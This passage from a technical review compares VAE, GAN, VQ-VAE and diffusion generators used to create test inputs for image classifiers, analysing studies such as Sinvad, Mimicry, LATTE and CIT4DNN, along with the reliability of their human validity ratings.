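At the high step in the 2025 benchmark, the share of MNIST failures that raters confirmed as true misclassifications was about seven percentage points higher for the GAN than for the VAE. In the 2026 study, changing one number in a single trained GAN changed the equivalent share by 36 points. Even the low end of that result's confidence interval, nine points, is about as large as the benchmark's difference between the GAN and the VAE.

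A comparison that runs each family at one untuned setting could therefore rank the VAE and the GAN in either order on MNIST. The choice of setting is less likely to explain the diffusion model's advantage on CIFAR-10. The benchmark's raters confirmed 43 per cent of the diffusion model's failures there, compared with 10 per cent for the VAE and 7 per cent for the GAN, and truncation changed the CIFAR-10 share by at most 16 points.

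Nobody has checked whether truncation would affect the benchmark's own GANs as strongly. Its GAN for small images is simpler than StyleGAN2 and has no $w$ to truncate. Shrinking $z$ instead is less reliable, and it produced visible artefacts in some of the larger models in the BigGAN paper.

The guidance scale in diffusion models is a similar setting, which *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023) likens to truncation. Maryam and colleagues used one pair of guidance values throughout, so their diffusion results also cover only one possible trade-off. Tuning every generator for the most valid images would not by itself make the comparison fair, because on MNIST that rule would have selected $\psi = 0.6$, where diversity was lower than at any other setting except 0.5.

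## Generator comparisons inside papers that propose new methods

Researchers who propose a new test input generator usually compare it with older tools. The new tool tends to have both a new generative model and a new search method, so its score does not show which of the two helped. A few of their papers also include smaller experiments that change only the generative model, and these are better evidence for choosing a generative model.

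### A VAE and a GAN on a drone network

In *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (2021), Toledo, Shriver and colleagues connected generative models to the network under test and ran existing falsifiers and verifiers on the combination. A falsifier looks for an input that makes the network's output break a given rule, while a verifier tries to prove that no such input exists.

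A falsifier that can choose any pixels usually returns something like static. Toledo and colleagues let it choose only the latent vector $z$, from which the generative model $M$ draws an image for the network $N$. The tools then check whether

$$N(M(z)) \text{ obeys the rule for every } z \in [-c, c]^d,$$

where $d$ is the length of the vector and $c$ limits each of its numbers.

Of the paper's 93 generative models, 92 were VAEs and one was a GAN. The GAN and one of the VAEs were trained to generate images for DroNet, a network that steers a drone. DroNet takes a 200 by 200 pixel black-and-white camera image and outputs a steering angle and a probability of collision. The ten rules require that the drone not turn sharply when a collision is unlikely. The falsifier, projected gradient descent (PGD), adjusts its input by following the network's gradients, and it was run five times on each rule.

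| | No generative model | VAE | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples in 50 runs | 50 | 28 | 9 |
| Rules broken, out of 10 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Median time per counterexample | 321 s | 146 s | 259 s |

This is a rare comparison of a VAE and a GAN under an identical search, with the same falsifier, network and rules. But the five runs on each rule are not independent, and when the results are counted by rule, the difference between six out of ten and two out of ten could be chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.17). The differences in time were not significant either. The VAE also had fully connected layers while the GAN was convolutional, and the comparison used only one trained model of each.

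Partial mode collapse could explain why the GAN produced only nine counterexamples while the VAE produced 28. Toledo and colleagues mention a common view that GANs miss more of the training data than VAEs do. However, the blur in the VAE's images may confuse DroNet, in which case some of the VAE's counterexamples are weak evidence of how DroNet handles real roads.

No outside raters saw the images. The researchers thought the VAE's images were blurrier and the GAN's had sharper lines but fewer recognisable road features. They also scored each counterexample by passing it through a separate VAE 100 times and averaging its structural similarity (SSIM) to the outputs. Scores were at least 0.42 with either generative model and at most 0.11 without one. This is good evidence against unrestricted pixel search, but scoring with a VAE is a doubtful way to compare a VAE with a GAN, for the same reason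 that using DAIV was.

Limiting each latent number separately also allows odd images. With $c = 3$, the limit in the first FashionMNIST experiment, a vector of 512 numbers can lie up to 68 units from the origin, whereas a random draw lies about 23 units away. PGD could therefore reach combinations of latent numbers that were absent from both generative models' training.

### How much one VAE differs from another

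Toledo and colleagues used 90 of their VAEs to study VAE design. They varied the length of the latent vector from 1 to 32, as well as the number and size of the layers, and ran PGD on 20 rules for a FashionMNIST classifier. One rule is that if the classifier labels an image a sneaker, it should rank "sandal" above "shirt".

PGD found between 866 and 1,306 counterexamples in 1,500 runs (58 to 87 per cent), depending on the length of the vector. That 29-point range within one family is not much smaller than the 38-point gap between the VAE and the GAN on DroNet, although the tasks differ. Longer vectors gave more varied images but also some strange ones, such as a sandal that seemed to be printed on a shirt. The gains levelled off once the vector had about eight numbers.

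Among the VAEs with eight latent numbers, the median similarity score rose from 0.58 with one hidden layer to 0.79 with four, while the number of counterexamples fell. Toledo and colleagues advise testers who want better images to use fewer layers, which contradicts their measurements.

How a VAE is trained can matter even more. In *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks*, Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) trained three types of VAE for their tool, CIT4DNN. The first was a basic VAE. The second better balanced the reconstruction error and the Kullback-Leibler term, and the third added a second training stage to bring the latent vectors closer to a standard normal distribution.

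The comparison used coverage and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Coverage is the share of real test images that have at least one generated image nearby, with distances computed from the activations of an image classifier. FID compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, and a lower value means a closer match. The TaxiNet dataset contains small pictures of airport runways, and the Udacity dataset contains frames from a driving simulator.

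| Dataset | Basic: coverage | FID | Balanced: coverage | FID | Two-stage: coverage | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14.5% | 89 | 75.6% | 44 | 75.1% | 43 |
| FashionMNIST | 32.2% | 161 | 51.8% | 105 | 57.4% | 92 |
| SVHN | 45.2% | 137 | 74.2% | 49 | 76.9% | 62 |
| TaxiNet | 0.3% | 379 | 80.7% | 68 | 89.7% | 43 |
| Udacity | 5.9% | 154 | 18.3% | 139 | 27.4% | 120 |

On MNIST, rebalancing the VAE's loss raised coverage from 14.5 to 75.6 per cent. A tester who sampled the basic VAE at random would miss most kinds of digit and might wrongly blame VAEs in general. The comparison changed the generative model and used no search, but Dola and colleagues did not count failures for each type of model. Only the co-authors judged the images, checking them for visible anomalies.

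The more recent *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) compared an ordinary VAE with three vector-quantised VAEs (VQ-VAEs), the code-based type that Mzoughi and colleagues recommended for Sinvad. The VQ-VAEs had 128, 256 and 512 codes. All three had a lower FID than the ordinary VAE, and their images were closer to real ones. Duan and colleagues present this as a test of how the generative model affects testing, but they measured only image quality. The result supports the recommendation but does not show that a VQ-VAE would produce more true misclassifications.

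### Covering the latent space, including its edges

CIT4DNN is designed to spread its tests evenly over a VAE's latent space rather than to search for failures. It divides the range of each latent dimension into 20 intervals of equal probability, then chooses vectors so that every possible combination of intervals for any three dimensions occurs at least once. The MNIST VAE has nine latent dimensions, which gives 84 sets of three and up to $84 \times 20^3 = 672{,}000$ combinations. Each image covers 84 combinations, so about 14,700 images were enough.

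The tool can also sample only rare vectors. When every latent number follows a standard normal distribution, most vectors lie at a similar distance from the origin, and few lie much nearer or farther away. Dola and colleagues compared vectors from the central 99 per cent of distances with vectors outside the central 99.99 per cent. They counted a fault whenever two classifiers disagreed about an image or, for the driving and runway datasets, whenever two networks gave clearly different directions.

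| Dataset | Faults among ordinary images | Faults among rare images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| FashionMNIST | 24.4% | 27.0% |
| SVHN | 18.6% | 24.6% |
| TaxiNet | 12.9% | 17.0% |
| Udacity | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Dola and colleagues conclude that fault density increases as images become rarer. The increase on MNIST is large, but their study of realism covered only the ordinary images, and nobody checked how many of the rare ones were still digits. They also expect vectors too far out in the latent space to produce images unlike the training data. Two classifiers will often disagree about an image with no recognizable digit, so some of the extra faults may come from invalid images.

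The same doubt applies to their results on diversity. They compared CIT4DNN with DeepHyperion-CS, which varies hand-chosen features of a digit and uses no generative model. They sorted both tools' digits into a grid by features such as brightness and slant. CIT4DNN's ordinary and rare images together filled more of the grid in under two minutes than DeepHyperion-CS did in an hour. However, a misshapen digit fills a cell just as a well-formed one does, and the rare images filled more cells than the ordinary ones.

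CIT4DNN's systematic method saved effort compared with random sampling from the same VAE. On MNIST, random sampling took about 100,000 vectors to cover every combination among the ordinary images. Among the rare images, it covered only 88 per cent of combinations after an hour and 1.5 billion vectors, while CIT4DNN finished in 74 seconds. Because only the sampling changed, the result concerns search and not the choice of generative model.

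### New tools compared with Sinvad

Dola and colleagues also compared CIT4DNN with Sinvad. Among ordinary MNIST images, Sinvad found 842 faults in five hours and CIT4DNN found 671. When CIT4DNN generated twice as many images, it found 1,339 faults in 50 seconds. Across the datasets, it covered about five times as many three-way combinations as Sinvad, but CIT4DNN guarantees full coverage of those combinations by design. Both tools use VAEs, so the comparison doesn't show whether a GAN would do better.

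Mimicry, the tool by Weißl and colleagues, does bring a GAN into the comparison. Like the style mixing in the truncation study, it blends the StyleGAN vectors of a seed and a rival class, here the class that the classifier ranks second:

$$w' = \kappa w_0 + (1 - \kappa) w_g,$$

where $w_0$ belongs to the seed and $w_g$ to the rival. The weight $\kappa$ can differ from layer to layer. In StyleGAN2, the first three layers mainly control shape and perspective, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the last ones control colour. The search could therefore give a car the colours of a truck but keep the car's shape. Weißl and colleagues argue that a VAE or an ordinary GAN offers less control because it has, in effect, only one such layer.

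Weißl and colleagues tested Mimicry against Sinvad and DeepJanus on MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and had human assessors check the images. Mimicry had higher validity and label preservation, and its lead was larger on more complex datasets. They reported that the two older tools produced mainly corrupted or invalid images. For MNIST, this is hard to reconcile with the 2023 study. When its raters agreed on an MNIST image from either tool, they always accepted it.

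Among these method papers, Mimicry provides the best evidence for a GAN-based tool because of its human ratings. But Mimicry differs from Sinvad in its generative model, its optimiser and its choice of a target class, so its results can't be attributed to the StyleGAN alone. They may also depend on truncation, which Merabishvili and colleagues later varied in the same generators.

Duan and colleagues then compared both tools with their own, LATTE, which is built on a VQ-VAE. LATTE encodes a seed and an "anchor", a real image from another class, and moves part of the way from one to the other. It divides the line between them into ten equal steps, and the default is to take three:

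$$z' = z_{\text{seed}} + 0.3\,(z_{\text{anchor}} - z_{\text{seed}}).$$

The VQ-VAE then replaces the result with the nearest codes and decodes them. LATTE does no further search, and each anchor gives one image. It counts a failure whenever the classifier labels that image differently from the seed.

| | Sinvad | Mimicry | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures, MNIST (LeNet-4) | 322 | 2,451 | 2,982 |
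| Failures, CIFAR-10 (VGG16) | 684 | 4,287 | 5,513 |
| Failures, ImageNet (ResNet50) | 815 | 5,429 | 6,284 |
| Distance from seed, MNIST | 0.135 | 0.159 | 0.112 |
| Distance from seed, CIFAR-10 | 0.124 | 0.142 | 0.103 |
| Distance from seed, ImageNet | 0.093 | 0.114 | 0.066 |

In Duan and colleagues' comparison, a StyleGAN tool outperforms the VAE tool Sinvad, and a VQ-VAE tool outperforms both. They describe this as a comparison of complete pipelines, because the tools differ in their search as well as their generative model. It is also unclear what Sinvad used to generate full-sized ImageNet images. Mzoughi and colleagues got black images when they tried this with Sinvad's own VAE.

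LATTE's lead over Mimicry is fairly small, at 9 to 29 per cent across the six classifiers, and the published numbers are too inconsistent to fully support it. For LeNet-5, the main results list 2,875 failures at the default setting, but the text of a later experiment gives over 4,300 at the same setting. The difference is more than twice LATTE's lead of 561 failures on that classifier. Duan and colleagues also chose LATTE's default setting after seeing how failures and distance changed on classifiers from the main comparison, but ran the older tools in their original configurations.

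No one rated the images. The distances in the table come from DINOv2, a network that turns images into lists of features, and show only how close an image stays to its seed. Like the perceptual distance in the 2025 assessment of Sinvad and AdvGAN, they don't show whether a 9 has become a 4. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that a changed label is a sign of instability, not proof of an error.

Whether generated images keep their seed's class matters most for LATTE's diversity results. Diversity was measured as the number of different wrong labels the classifier gave for each seed, and LATTE scored highest on every dataset. But LATTE moves each seed towards examples of all the other classes, whereas Mimicry targets likely rivals. If an image turns into one of those other classes, the classifier can label it correctly and the label will still be counted as a wrong one.

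### Diffusion and flow models

Method papers have begun to use diffusion models. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) introduces HyNeA, which adapts a diffusion model separately for each image, so the tester can control what the model generates without a specially prepared dataset. The paper claims that HyNeA reveals more informative failures than earlier generative tools on several vision tasks. Because HyNeA's control method is also new, an advantage over those tools would not by itself show that diffusion models are better than VAEs or GANs.

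*Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) compares GANs with six diffusion methods, including DiffuseMix and Pix2Pix-Zero. It groups DCGAN, CycleGAN and neural style transfer under GANs, although style transfer does not normally involve one. A retrieval system returns pictures that resemble a query instead of choosing one label, so its failures are not the same as misclassifications.

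*VeriFlow* (2024) uses a flow model, an invertible network that maps random vectors to images and back, to keep a verifier on images that resemble the training data. Toledo and colleagues used their VAEs for much the same purpose. *VeriFlow*'s digit experiments compare counterexamples found with and without the flow model. They test the value of using a generative model, but don't show whether a flow model would work better than a VAE or a GAN.

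## Where the studies disagree and why

Seven studies supply most of the evidence on VAE and GAN generators, and no two of them share a design.

| Study | Generator | What the search changes | Search | Datasets | Raters | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | VAE | Latent vector | Hill climbing or genetic algorithm | MNIST and EMNIST in the human study | About 300 per dataset | Resemblance to two classes |
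| Dunn and colleagues | BigGAN | Activations in early layers | Gradient descent | ImageNet | Five per image | Whether the intended class is visible |
| Riccio and Tonella | VAE and GAN; BigGAN for both tools on ImageNet | Latent vector (Sinvad) or activations (Feature Perturbations) | Each tool's own | MNIST, SVHN, ImageNet | Two per image | Validity, label preservation |
| Weißl and colleagues | StyleGAN and VAE | Style vector (Mimicry) or latent vector (Sinvad) | Each tool's own | MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, ImageNet | About 20 per dataset | Distance from the boundary, validity, label preservation |
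| Mzoughi and colleagues | VAE, and a GAN that outputs pixel noise | Latent vector or pixels | Each tool's own | MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet | None | Failure rates, LPIPS, size of change, time |
| Maryam and colleagues | VAE, GAN, diffusion | Latent vector | One genetic algorithm for all | MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, two ImageNet classes | Two per image | Failures, rounds, validity, label preservation |
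| Merabishvili and colleagues | StyleGAN2 | Style vector | Binary search, or truncation alone | MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 | Two for all images | Valid example of the class, LPIPS diversity |

People rated images from both a VAE tool and a GAN tool in only three of these studies: those by Riccio and Tonella, Weißl and colleagues, and Maryam and colleagues.

### Two ways to count valid images

Riccio and Tonella reported that 90 per cent of Sinvad's SVHN images were valid. Maryam and colleagues benchmarked a VAE on the same dataset and reported 52 per cent at the low perturbation step and 39 per cent at the high step. About half of the gap arises because Riccio and Tonella removed images from the total when the raters disagreed on them, while Maryam and colleagues left them in.

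The 2023 counts can be recalculated over all images, which puts them on the benchmark's denominator.

| 2023 tool and dataset | Both accepted | Both rejected | Split | Published validity | Validity over all images | Closest benchmark result, low / high step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinvad, MNIST | 96 | 0 | 4 | 100% | 96% | VAE: 50% / 74% |
| Feature Perturbations, MNIST | 93 | 1 | 6 | 99% | 93% | GAN: 75% / 70% |
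| Sinvad, SVHN | 67 | 7 | 26 | 90% | 67% | VAE: 52% / 39% |
| Feature Perturbations, SVHN | 61 | 14 | 25 | 81% | 61% | GAN: 31% / 36% |
| Sinvad with BigGAN, ImageNet | 6 | 4 | 10 | 60% | 30% | GAN, pizza: 89% / 87% |
| Feature Perturbations, ImageNet | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | GAN, pizza: 89% / 87% |

For VAE images on SVHN, the rate is 67 per cent, compared with 52 and 39 per cent. The difference between 67 and 52 could be chance, because the low-step rate comes from only 33 images. The difference between 67 and 39 is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001).

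The counting rule does not explain all of the disagreement, as another calculation confirms. In 2023, raters accepted Sinvad's SVHN images in 160 of 200 individual ratings, or 80 per cent. Maryam and colleagues do not publish individual ratings, but their counts set an upper limit on the acceptance rate. At the high step, both raters accepted 26 of the VAE's 66 images. Even if exactly one rater had accepted each of the other 40, the rate would have been only 70 per cent. On MNIST, the same calculation gives at most 87 per cent for the benchmark's VAE, compared with 98 per cent for Sinvad.

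The remaining gap affects both VAE and GAN tools. Between the 2023 study and the benchmark's high step, validity over all images fell by 22 points for the VAE tools and 23 for the GAN tools on MNIST, and by 28 and 25 points on SVHN. These similar drops suggest that the cause lies in the raters, the classifiers or the search. A better classifier is a plausible cause, since Riccio and Tonella had found earlier that inputs that make good classifiers fail are more often unrecognisable. The choice of digits may also matter, because all the 2023 seeds were 5s.

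Even the same tool's validity varies between studies. When Weißl and colleagues tested Sinvad, their raters recognised a digit in its MNIST images 79 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent of individual ratings in a 2023 study. The figures for SVHN were 67 and 80 per cent. Weißl and colleagues used a different classifier and searched for images on its decision boundary, which need not be failures.

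### What two raters can establish

Two people often agree by chance, especially if both accept most images. Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa correct for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Neither Riccio and Tonella nor Maryam and colleagues report it, but the 2023 counts are detailed enough to calculate Fleiss' version.

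The raters agreed on 74 per cent of Sinvad's SVHN images. With an acceptance rate of 80 per cent, they would have agreed on 68 per cent by chance ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$), so kappa is only 0.19. Random answers at that rate would have produced about 64 joint acceptances, 4 joint rejections and 32 disagreements, compared with the actual 67, 7 and 26. Across all five tools, kappa is about 0.61 on MNIST and 0.33 on SVHN.

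The result is worse for Sinvad's ImageNet images, where raters agreed no more often than chance. They accepted the images 55 per cent of the time, and random answers at that rate would give about six joint acceptances, four joint rejections and ten splits, which matches the actual counts. The published validity of 60 per cent therefore gives no evidence about which images were valid. People still clearly doubted these images far more than those from Feature Perturbations, which received 40 acceptances out of 40.

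Two careful raters can still get a low kappa, because they will split at random if every image is equally blurry. Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when almost every image is valid. For Sinvad's MNIST images, it is slightly below zero, although the raters agreed on 96 out of 100.

More ratings per image would help to distinguish careless rating from real ambiguity. If half of all people would accept an image, two raters will still agree on whether to accept it half of the time. Weißl and colleagues had about 20 usable raters per dataset, enough to recognise most images of this kind, but showed them only ten images from each tool. Their percentages are therefore much less precise as estimates for the tool than for those ten images.

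They also recruited 30 people per dataset and discarded about a third for answering an attention question wrongly. The 2023 study and the benchmark also used only one attention check per survey, which some inattentive people will pass by luck. Even small error rates matter when both raters must accept an image. If each rater wrongly rejected 14 per cent of valid digits, only 74 per cent would pass, which is the benchmark's validity rate for VAE images on MNIST at the high step.

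Rating errors are also correlated, because each pair of people judged about ten images. Fisher's exact test treats every image as independent, so it makes differences look somewhat more certain than they are. Riccio and Tonella mixed images from all the tools in each survey, so that a careless rater affected every tool. This reduces the risk of bias in comparisons between tools within the study, but not in comparisons with studies that used other raters.

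Other researchers report disagreement more openly. *DILLEMA* (2025), which alters test images with diffusion and language models, gives the number of questions discarded for lack of consensus. For pictures of pedestrians, the published validity is 84.6 per cent after the removal of two questions out of 15. That is 11 of the remaining 13 questions; counted against all 15, validity would be 73 per cent. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, raters could answer "Unsure", and the results include the share of such answers and Fleiss' kappa. Merabishvili and colleagues settled disagreements by discussion, so none remain to be counted, and they describe their two-person check as a lightweight filter that introduces subjectivity.

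Two raters per image are enough to establish large differences between tools in the same study, but too few to determine whether a particular image is valid. Small differences between studies also mean little with so few raters.

### Why did one BigGAN keep its pizzas?

In 2023, raters saw a pizza in all 20 of the BigGAN images from Feature Perturbations. In the benchmark, also with a BigGAN, raters saw one in 36 of 77 valid images at the low step and 44 of 86 at the high step. Twenty images is a small sample, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. At the benchmark's high-step rate of 51 per cent, the probability of raters seeing a pizza in all 20 images would be less than one in 500,000.

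The raters chose from four answers in the 2023 study and eleven in the benchmark. The shorter list made "pizza" easier to choose, but it included an obvious alternative, the class that the classifier had predicted. The benchmark's raters, choosing from the same eleven answers, saw a pizza in 93 and 86 per cent of the diffusion model's valid images. The longer list may have reduced the number of GAN images labelled "pizza", but it is unlikely to have halved it.

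The difference in classifiers is also a weak explanation. Riccio and Tonella tested VGG16, while Maryam and colleagues tested VGG19 with batch normalisation, a deeper version of the same design. Fooling the deeper network may have required larger changes to the inputs, but the diffusion model's inputs were tested on the same network and most kept their labels.

The difference in how the two BigGANs were trained deserves more attention. Riccio and Tonella used a pretrained model from BigGAN's developers, while Maryam and colleagues list 15 days of training for theirs and describe a machine with one graphics card. The two networks seem to share an architecture but not their weights, and the second may produce worse pizza images. Neither study had people rate the seeds, although Dunn and colleagues' judges had rejected more than a quarter of BigGAN's unaltered images.

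The tools also changed the images differently. Feature Perturbations follows the classifier's gradients and adjusts activations in the generator's early layers, while the benchmark adds random noise to the input vector. Sinvad's ImageNet run helps test this explanation because it used the same pretrained BigGAN, classifier and answer list as Feature Perturbations but made random changes to the input vector. Raters confirmed only five of its 20 images (25 per cent) as pizzas, compared with 44 per cent of the benchmark's 99 high-step failures.

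In both random searches of the input vector, more than half of the pizza images thus no longer counted as pizzas, even though Sinvad had the advantages of a short answer list and a pretrained BigGAN. The method of perturbation is therefore the best-supported explanation, although differences in training may have contributed. Most of Sinvad's failures were images that at least one rater could not recognise as any object, whereas the benchmark's GAN often produced a recognisable object that was no longer a pizza.

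The comparison also can't separate the effect of the choice of layer from the effect of using gradients. A gradient search on BigGAN's input vector, with the same seeds and raters, would show which of the two matters.

### How far should a search move?

Riccio and Tonella advise testers to perturb latent vectors carefully. Maryam and colleagues conclude that larger steps speed up the search without harming the images, but also recommend careful constraints on latent vectors. Merabishvili and colleagues find that moving vectors closer to the average made more MNIST images acceptable. Much of this apparent conflict disappears when the size of each step is considered separately from the total distance and direction of the search.

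In the benchmark, a step ten times larger does not take the search ten times further, because the program stops at the first failure. The average number of rounds times the initial step gives a rough limit on the distance travelled, ignoring rounds in which the program doubled the step. The teddy bear task suits this calculation because nearly every usable seed led to a failure at both settings.

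| Generator, teddy bears | Rounds, low step | Rounds, high step | Distance limit, low step | Distance limit, high step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 13.6 | 1.4 | 14 | 14 |
| GAN | 98.3 | 26.4 | 98 | 264 |
| Diffusion | 48.5 | 6.6 | 48 | 66 |

The distances are in units of each generator's low step, so they can be compared between the two settings but not between generators. The larger step raised the limit by a factor of at most 2.7, and it did not change the limit for the VAE. The finding that larger steps did little harm is therefore not evidence that a search can safely go much further from its seed.

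The benchmark's high step is also small compared with the mutations in the 2023 study. If BigGAN's 128 latent numbers follow a standard normal distribution, the high step changes each by about 0.009, which gives the whole mutation a length of about 0.1. Sinvad, as Riccio and Tonella describe it, adds a standard normal number to only one element, so its mutations typically have a length of about 1, roughly ten times that of the benchmark's high mutations.

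The ratings fit this difference. Both raters accepted 30 per cent of Sinvad's BigGAN images as real objects, compared with 87 per cent of the benchmark's BigGAN pizzas at the high step. More lenient raters probably don't explain the gap, since the benchmark's raters accepted fewer digits than those in 2023. The benchmark also clamped its vectors and trained its own BigGAN, so the comparison does not isolate step size. But it supports the 2023 advice, and the benchmark's claim about larger steps applies only within a range of steps that were already small.

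Riccio and Tonella make a similar point about tools that change pixels. Some of these tools limit each change, but many small changes can still add up to an unrecognisable picture. Riccio and Tonella suggest limiting the total distance between the seed and the altered image. The benchmark's search has no such limit in the latent space, and adding one would test their advice more directly than another comparison of step sizes.

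Truncation shows that the direction in which a vector moves matters as well as the distance. In the 2026 study, truncation alone moved a vector up to halfway towards the average, and the annotators still saw the original class in 60 of 75 failures. Truncation moves the vector towards those that were common in training, while random noise may move it in any direction. But Merabishvili and colleagues warn that strong truncation may cause mode collapse and artificially raise validity, so they did not go below $\psi = 0.5$.

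Mzoughi and colleagues conclude, more pessimistically, that tools with high failure rates tend to produce less natural images because they need stronger changes. Their MNIST results do not fit this pattern. AdvGAN had both the highest failure rate, at 99.1 per cent, and the best LPIPS score, while DeepFault had a failure rate of 99 per cent and a slightly worse LPIPS score. Where the pattern does appear, it is partly because LPIPS measures distance from the seed and so tends to give stronger changes worse scores.

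### Results that hold across studies

Among valid SVHN images, the VAE tools preserved fewer labels than the GAN tools in all three studies with ratings of both. The pattern is less consistent across all rated images, including those that raters found invalid.

| SVHN results | VAE: label kept, valid images | GAN: label kept, valid images | VAE: label kept, all images | GAN: label kept, all images |
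|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riccio and Tonella | 9% | 46% | 6% | 28% |
| Weißl and colleagues | 20% | 28% | 13% | 24% |
| Maryam and colleagues, low step | 41% | 45% | 21% | 14% |
| Maryam and colleagues, high step | 31% | 50% | 12% | 18% |

Weißl and colleagues publish only the rates over all images, so the rates for valid images have to be calculated by dividing label preservation by validity. The results are approximate because raters could select several classes.

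Only the 2023 difference is large enough to be convincing alone, and the benchmark's low-step results reverse when all images are included. The pattern is probably real, but its size depends heavily on the tools and settings. A measure that does not depend on raters also supports the pattern. Weißl and colleagues counted how often the classifier's top two predictions for the final image no longer included the seed's class. On SVHN, this happened with 23 per cent of Sinvad's images and 1 per cent of Mimicry's.

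The pattern does not extend to every dataset. On CIFAR-10, Mimicry kept 47 per cent of its labels and Sinvad, a VAE tool, kept 26 per cent. But on ImageNet, Sinvad kept 24 per cent and Mimicry 19 per cent, while their validity was almost equal at 71 per cent. Weißl and colleagues explain that Sinvad mostly blurred the photographs, which left enough of the original object for people to recognise, whereas Mimicry mixed features of two classes into unfamiliar objects.

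Neither type of generator does consistently better on MNIST. In the 2023 study, true misclassifications made up 56 per cent of all failures for Sinvad and 50 per cent for Feature Perturbations. At the benchmark's high step, they made up 36 per cent for the VAE and 44 per cent for the GAN. Both differences could easily be chance. Mimicry kept more labels than Sinvad (46 per cent against 36), but those figures come from ten images per tool.

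The most consistent result is that every VAE and GAN tool in these three studies kept a smaller share of its labels on SVHN than on MNIST, at both steps in the benchmark. The generators may not be the only cause, because DLFuzz, which only adds faint noise, showed the same drop in 2023.
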